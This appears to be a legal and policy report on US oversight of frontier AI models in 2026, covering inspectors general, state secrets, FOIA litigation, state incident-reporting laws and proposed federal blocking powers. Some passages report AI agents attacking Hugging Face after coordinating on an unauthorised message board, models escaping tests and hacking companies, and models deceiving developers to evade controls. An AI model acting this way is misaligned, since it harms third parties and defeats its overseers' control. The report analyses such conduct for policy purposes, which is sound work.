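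Public hearings with officials have worked better. When Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's export-control chief, testified in July, he did not reveal the evidence against Fable 5, but he admitted that no interagency review had preceded the order. Critics could use that fact to challenge the order's legality.

### Watchdogs inside the executive branch

Most large agencies have an inspector general, an official who investigates waste, fraud and abuse and reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The NSA's inspector general could examine whether staff had threatened an AI company, and the Commerce Department's could examine the Fable 5 order. Inspectors general can read nearly all of their agency's records, including classified ones, and subpoena documents from private companies, but they cannot reverse a decision.

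The White House has no inspector general of its own, so none oversees its Office of the National Cyber Director, which helped run the review of new models. Inspectors general at other agencies could examine their own agency's part in the review. But the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence can each block an investigation on national security grounds, if they tell Congress.

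The President can also dismiss inspectors general, which may discourage them from investigating White House projects. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five seats, published detailed reports on NSA surveillance after Edward Snowden's leaks. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, and the board needs three members for a quorum. Even a full board could do little about AI models, because Congress limited its work to measures against terrorism. It could review an AI system that the NSA used to find terrorists, but not a request to delay GPT-5.6.

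### Who can blow the whistle?

An intelligence officer who thinks such a request was illegal can send an "urgent concern" to an inspector general:

1. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
2. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency or the Director of National Intelligence.
3. That official has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.
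4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the officer can go to the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow instructions on protecting secrets.

The complaint must concern an intelligence activity, and it is again unclear what that term covers. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it after Justice Department lawyers advised him that the call was not an intelligence activity under his authority. The inspector general then wrote to the congressional committees, which is how Congress learned that the complaint existed. The administration released it after weeks of pressure. The route worked, but only because the inspector general persisted.

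The law forbids agencies to punish officers who use this route, but an officer who suffers retaliation generally has to ask an inspector general for help instead of suing. The law does not protect anyone who gives classified information to a reporter. Civil servants outside the intelligence agencies have more freedom. For example, a CAISI scientist could lawfully tell a newspaper that officials had broken the law, as long as they didn't reveal classified information or a company's trade secrets.

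### A customer who tries to sue

Suppose a small firm in Denver uses a frontier model to test hospitals' networks for weaknesses. An NSA official phones the developer, which withdraws the model the same day and tells customers only that it is doing "a safety review". The firm loses two hospital contracts.

At first the firm does not know that it has anyone in government to sue. Even if a newspaper reports the call, the firm needs standing, which means it must show a real injury that the government caused and that a court can remedy.

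In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court made it hard to establish standing, the right to sue, in national security cases. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups feared that the NSA would use Section 702 to collect their conversations with people abroad. The Court held, five to four, that they could not sue because they had not shown that the harm was "certainly impending". They could not prove that the NSA was targeting their contacts because its list of targets was secret. Some had paid for flights to avoid using the phone, but the Court said people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a harm they fear if that harm is not certainly impending.

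The Denver firm is in a better position because it has already lost two contracts. But under *Murthy v. Missouri*, the case about social media posts, it would still have to show that another such request is likely and that the call caused the loss. The developer may have acted on its own worries about the model instead.

A plaintiff that establishes standing would still need to find out what the official said on the call. The government would argue that the call was a friendly request, not a final decision that a court could review. If the Commerce Department had sent an export order instead, the firm would have had a definite decision to challenge, but Congress has sharply limited court review of those orders.

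At this stage the government could claim the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). A B-29 bomber carrying secret electronic equipment had crashed in Georgia in 1948, killing three civilian engineers. Their widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Court accepted the privilege claim without reading the report. It held that the head of the department must make the claim personally, and that a judge must then decide whether there is a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets.

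The report, which became public decades later, describes maintenance failures on the plane but contains very little about the secret equipment. Defenders of the ruling point out that even minor details might have helped the Soviet Union in 1948. But the widows' lawyers could have used the maintenance failures to prove negligence, so a judge should at least have read the report.

In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), three Muslim men in California claimed that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques because of their religion. They relied on a surveillance statute that lets judges examine secret evidence in private, but the Supreme Court held unanimously that this procedure did not replace the state secrets privilege. Congress has provided no comparable procedure for requests to AI companies, so the Denver firm would have an even weaker argument against the privilege.

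The developer might still win part of its case. If it had already announced the request, the government could hardly claim that the request's existence was secret. The developer could also argue that the NSA has no power to order a model offline, whatever its reasons, so the judge would not need to see any intelligence. That argument works only if the call amounted to an order. The best evidence of that would be notes or a recording of the call, which the NSA would want to protect.

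The firm could sue the developer for breach of contract instead. To defend itself, the developer might then reveal the request. But most such contracts let the developer suspend service, and the government can join a private lawsuit to protect its secrets. It did so when five men accused a Boeing subsidiary, Jeppesen, of helping the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. In 2010 an appeals court dismissed their case by six votes to five because of the state secrets privilege.

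Courts find out far more when officials act openly against a company that is willing to sue than when they act privately. In Anthropic's lawsuit over the Pentagon designation, the judge cited internal emails and the memorandum officials had used to justify it. Officials who want to avoid scrutiny therefore have a reason to phone a company instead of acting openly.

### Asking for the records

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency, without giving a reason. The agency normally has 20 working days to respond, and a dissatisfied requester can sue. A judge can read disputed records in private and order the agency to release them. Four exemptions matter most for frontier AI:

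- **Exemption 1** covers properly classified information.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute keeps secret. The NSA has a broad statute of this kind, which protects information about its activities even if nobody has classified it. Export licensing has another, and FOIA Advisor (2026) noted a ruling that rejected a requester's reading of it.
- **Exemption 4** covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2019, a company need not show that disclosure would seriously damage its competitive position.
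- **Exemption 5** covers legal advice and internal discussion before a decision, but generally not the final policy.

An agency can also refuse to say whether it has any records. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the Glomar Explorer, a ship the CIA used to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. In the first famous case, in 1975, a journalist asked for records of the CIA's private attempts to persuade newspapers not to report on the ship, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

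The NSA has given the same reply about its dealings with Google. After Chinese hackers attacked the company in 2010, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked for the NSA's correspondence with it. In 2012 an appeals court ruled that the agency could refuse to confirm or deny that any existed, because an answer could show whether it considered the security flaws involved a danger to government systems. Someone who asked today whether the NSA had requested a delay to a particular AI model would very likely get the same reply.

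An agency cannot give this reply about something it has officially acknowledged. A senator's remark does not normally count as official acknowledgement, so Warner's statement would not force the NSA to confirm its test. But the NSA itself said in December that it works with AI companies. That would make it harder for the agency to refuse to say whether it has any records about them, though it could still refuse to discuss a particular model.

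### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, used these rules to ask four agencies for the text of the government's framework for reviewing new models, the names of participants and the legal basis. The cyber director's office said it would need more than 20 days, and the Commerce Department's export office and the Treasury did not respond to the group's request for faster processing. The group sued on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) argues that new models come out so often that records released at the usual pace would be useless.

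Agencies usually answer Freedom of Information Act requests slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reported that the government's backlog reached a record in the 2025 fiscal year, and that simple requests to the Department of Education took 171 days on average. Protect Democracy got an answer in less than three months, probably because it had sued and had agreed in September to narrow its request.

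The answer, on 30 October, was a refusal. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that it did so despite the September agreement. But the government had to provide a list describing each record, and the list itself was informative:

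| Record | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| The seven-page framework | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| An unsigned draft of a presidential order about AI security, also seven pages | 24 May | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The first email is dated more than a month before the framework was finished and one day before OpenAI announced its limited preview of GPT-5.6. The list describes the partners as "cleared" for early access. This supports reports that officials approved them individually, but it does not show whether officials rejected any.

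The government pointed only to the draft order for the legal basis. That draft includes discussion with the Justice Department's lawyers, who may have written a fuller opinion, but their department was not among the four defendants. If they did not write one, officials may have set up the review with no legal analysis beyond what went into the order.

The government's strongest case is for withholding the partners' names, because companies normally keep customer lists confidential. Its claim that the framework is classified is harder to accept. In August a White House official suggested to Axios that it was unclassified, saying that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it. Officials may have classified the framework later, which the rules allow under strict conditions, or the official may have been describing only part of it. Either way, the government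 has to explain why it cannot release even a few sentences of a document whose contents it described to more than ten companies.

The government's other grounds for withholding the framework also look weak. For Exemption 3, it relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects threat information that companies share. Rules that officials wrote for companies do not obviously qualify. Exemption 5 is a poor fit for a finished policy that officials have shared outside the government. As of early November, no judge had ruled on these claims.

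Publishing the rules would matter to small AI developers as well as campaigners. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies puts smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. A small developer cannot prepare for a review if it does not know what would trigger one.

The public has also lost a source of information that did not require records requests. De Mooy noted that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. FOIA may also not cover the President's new AI task force. In 1993 an appeals court held that the Act did not cover a similar group of senior officials, led by the Vice President, that advised President Reagan on regulation. People could still request copies of such a group's records from its members'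 own departments.

### What developers must report to the states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish their safety plans and a report on each new model, though they can remove details to protect trade secrets or national security.

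Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
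- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour

A catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the AI break-ins of 2026 fell well below this threshold, as nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might fit the fourth category. According to the Protect Democracy complaint, outside investigators found that about 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Lawyers would still disagree about whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much the catastrophic risk had increased.

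The public sees little of what the state receives. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the emergency office publishes only an anonymized yearly summary, starting in 2027. About five weeks after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI published a 37-page account that gave outsiders far more information than such a summary could. A company with more to hide might not disclose as much, which is a good reason to have a reporting law.

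SB 53 also protects employees who work on managing serious incidents if they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The law does not protect leaks of classified information.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. The act allows only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and publish a yearly report. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the events of 2026.

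Neither law requires a developer to reveal that federal officials asked it to delay a model or stop a line of research. The encryption weaknesses would probably not count as an incident, because finding a mathematical flaw does not injure anyone or deceive the developer. OpenAI chose to announce the government's request about GPT-5.6, though it could lawfully have said nothing.

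## What public powers have been proposed?

Members of Congress have proposed several public powers over dangerous AI models, but none had become law by early December 2026. The three most ambitious bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block a model. They differ in what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could release its model unless the Commerce Secretary found an emergency, while under the MONITOR Act it would need approval first. Anthropic has drafted a proposal for a narrower government power to block models, and OpenAI has proposed tests and audits.

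### The bills and where they stand

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Developers would have to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model and let private auditors check their work. The penalty would be $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft ran to more than 250 pages and also covered research, education and jobs, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

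The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its effect on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan has since published a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that Obernolte had not formally joined the revised version, but that he and Trahan were still talking.

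Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy are sponsoring the SAFE AI Act. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service.

| Proposal | Main power or duty | Who would test models | Stronger state laws | Status in early December 2026 |
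|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Safety reports before release, and audits | Private auditors with a CAISI licence | Overrides some for three years | Draft; the FRONTIER Act took over its part on frontier models |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Commerce Secretary can suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk | Private auditors with a Commerce Department licence | Bars new state duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports | In a House committee |
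| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards | Independent auditors | Remain in force | Published by Trahan without Obernolte |
| MONITOR Act | Developer needs approval before release | Independent auditors | Remain in force | Announced in the Senate on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block a release | Government staff inside the companies | Remain in force | Discussion draft |

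The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which existing hacking law mostly doesn't punish. Under the act, CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge of the work. Hashim thinks this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, but the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately.

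Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills quickly. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in summer 2026 had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican John Kennedy planned to introduce an AI "kill switch" bill on 16 September, but there was no timetable for a vote on it (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

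### How an emergency order would work

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, its release or the developer's own use of it. The Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to harm on the scale set in California's law: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also involve one of several listed dangers, including help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons beyond what is publicly available, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades human control.

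The procedure has these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and sends the developer a provisional order. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close. In that case he must explain in writing why he skipped this step.
2. Within three days, he sends the order and the reasons for it to four congressional committees.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. He has to show the developer all the information he relied on and demonstrate that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
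4. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of the facts. This lasts 90 days, and he can renew it only by making a new finding.
5. The Secretary publishes the final order. He can black out trade secrets or national security information, but must justify doing so. The developer can now challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington.

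A developer that disobeys the order could pay up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeys it could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would normally also cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its answers.

This is much fairer to a developer than the June order against Anthropic, which came with no reasons, hearing or end date. But the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order that short could end before any court could review it, except on constitutional grounds. The public might not get an explanation either, because the Secretary would have to publish his reasons if he withdrew a provisional order, but not if he let it expire.

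The bill would make these orders the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so a developer could argue that it covers a phone call from the NSA. Government lawyers would answer that a request the company may refuse does not limit anything. Officials could also avoid the clause by sending another export-control letter that gives a different reason, such as the risk of foreign military intelligence using the model.

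The bill also leaves out models trained with 10^26 computing operations or fewer, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing power, so a dangerous model could fall outside the law.

### How the Secretary would learn of a danger

The largest developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, which would report at least every six months. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, and developers would have the same deadline for reporting serious incidents. Reportable incidents include losing control of a model even if nobody gets hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents would be more likely to count than under California's law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* pointed out that the June draft had left out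 models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but the July bill includes them.

The bill makes an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for reading and judging these reports, and creates that position in one line of its definitions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises this. Congress would also need to provide money and technical staff.

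### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose an American company has finished a model and plans to launch it in two weeks. A classified NSA test suggests the model can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help. The company's own tests suggest it rarely succeeds and that its safeguards would stop most attackers.

Under current law, officials can ask the company to join the voluntary review and delay the launch. If it refuses, the Commerce Department can try another export order. Even if the order survived in court, the company could still launch on time in the United States by checking its customers' nationality, and a criminal there could use the model to attack a hospital.

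Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the launch for Americans too. He would have to explain how the model's hacking skill creates an imminent risk of mass injury or enormous damage, and the NSA's test alone does not show that risk. A preliminary determination would be enough to block the launch for the first 45 days. If he could not support a final order by then, the company could launch about a month late.

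Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not launch the model without approval, so officials would not have to prove an emergency first. An independent auditor would examine the model, and the company would have to wait even if the NSA's test later turned out to be wrong.

The FRONTIER Act works best when the evidence is strong and the danger is close. The MONITOR Act is safer when a danger is real but hard to prove in a few weeks, though it would delay harmless models. Neither approach necessarily deals with dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test inside the company. Of the three main bills, only the SAFE AI Act would have government staff test a model before the company uses it internally.

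### What other dangerous industries do

The United States already has public rules for several industries that handle dangerous things and sensitive information. Operating a nuclear power plant requires a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at every working plant and can order a plant to close immediately. In March 1987 the commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years.

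A plant's owner can ask for a hearing and argue that an immediate order lacks "adequate evidence", a phrase the FRONTIER Act also uses. The inspectors resemble the government testers that the SAFE AI Act would put inside AI companies. Both the hearings and the inspectors would work for AI, but the commission's pace would be too slow, because it can take years to approve a new reactor design and AI companies release new models every few months.

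From 2007 the Department of Homeland Security ran a programme to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. A site had to report if it held more than a set amount of any listed chemical, and the riskiest sites needed an approved security plan. Officials kept the plans confidential but published the list and the amounts. AI regulators could likewise publish what triggers a review, but they would find it harder to choose a threshold, because nobody can measure a model's hacking ability as simply as the weight of a chemical. The law behind the chemical programme was temporary, and Congress let it expire in July 2023, which could also happen to an AI programme set up under a temporary law.

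Regulators could name the companies involved in AI incidents without publishing dangerous details, as the US government already does for hospital data breaches. Hospitals have to tell patients when someone gets unauthorised access to their medical records. If a breach affects at least 500 people, the Department of Health and Human Services also names the hospital on a public website, but it doesn't publish the patients' records or instructions for repeating the attack. The public would learn far more from similar notices about AI incidents than from the anonymised yearly summaries planned in California.

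### What Anthropic and OpenAI would accept

Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but the AI companies could pay them. The draft would also override some state laws. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

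Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second criticism also applies partly to the July FRONTIER Act, which would prevent officials from using other laws to stop such a model. But the FRONTIER Act covers more kinds of danger than the draft, including chemical and nuclear weapons. After the June order, Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limiting the government's power to stop models.

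OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists the blueprint's main requirements as tests for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would tie government contracts to safety. None of these would by itself stop a company from selling a dangerous model to the public. The institute objected that the most important requirements depend on testing methods that do not exist yet. The bills have the same problem, since an auditor without good tests can check little more than whether a company followed its own plan.

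### Should the government have a power to block models?

Officials already restrict models without publishing standards for doing so, as they did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. More recently, according to Hashim and colleagues, the President's AI task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A statute would at least tell companies what the rules are and give them somewhere to appeal.

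Supporters also think companies should not be the only judges of their own products. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs pointed to models that had escaped from tests and hacked other companies, and said "no industry gets to police itself". The people at risk from a release include many who never agreed to use the model. That is a good argument for some outside control, but it doesn't establish how much is needed.

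**Delay and competition.** The Washington Examiner reported that AI companies objected to the auditing and data-sharing rules in the June draft. A developer that waits for approval may lose customers to a foreign competitor that does not. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors replied that they had tied its heavier duties to AI spending so that smaller companies could concentrate on building technology, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. For example, regular audits by licensed organisations would apply only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

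That answers the concern about small companies but not the one about foreign competition. An emergency power would place little burden on the industry if officials seldom used it, whereas the MONITOR Act could delay every model it covers. Congress could shorten the delay by setting a firm deadline for each decision and paying for enough testers to meet it.

A President could use a blocking power to punish a company he dislikes or help one he favours. The FRONTIER Act requires written reasons and reports to Congress, and bars the Secretary from issuing a second provisional order on the same facts. But the President can dismiss the Secretary at will, and the Secretary could overrule his own Under Secretary and choose the official who hears the developer's objections.

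An independent commission might resist pressure better. For example, no more than three of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's five members can belong to the same party. This protection is imperfect, since President Trump dismissed one of the commissioners in June 2025. Letting a judge review a provisional order within days would be a stronger safeguard, but the July bill allows this only for constitutional claims.

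A hearing could reveal how the NSA tests models, or teach attackers how to get past a model's safeguards. The FRONTIER Act lets officials redact published orders and send Congress a classified annex. It is less clear how a hearing would handle classified evidence, because the Secretary must give the developer everything he relied on. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had rules for closed hearings on classified matters, with access for people who have a security clearance. Congress could adopt similar rules for AI, so the risk of leaks justifies closing part of a hearing but not abolishing it.

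**Constitutional limits.** A requirement for approval before release would face the most serious challenge if courts decided that releasing a model is protected speech. The MONITOR Act is more vulnerable to that challenge than the FRONTIER Act because it would make developers seek permission even when nobody had found a danger. Defenders could argue, as with the June order, that the government is judging a model's abilities, not anyone's message.

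The FRONTIER Act would also be vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state film board could not block a film for long without a prompt decision by a judge. If that rule applied to AI models, a provisional order that most courts could not review for 45 days would probably be unconstitutional. The bill preserves constitutional claims, so a developer could make this argument as soon as it received the order.
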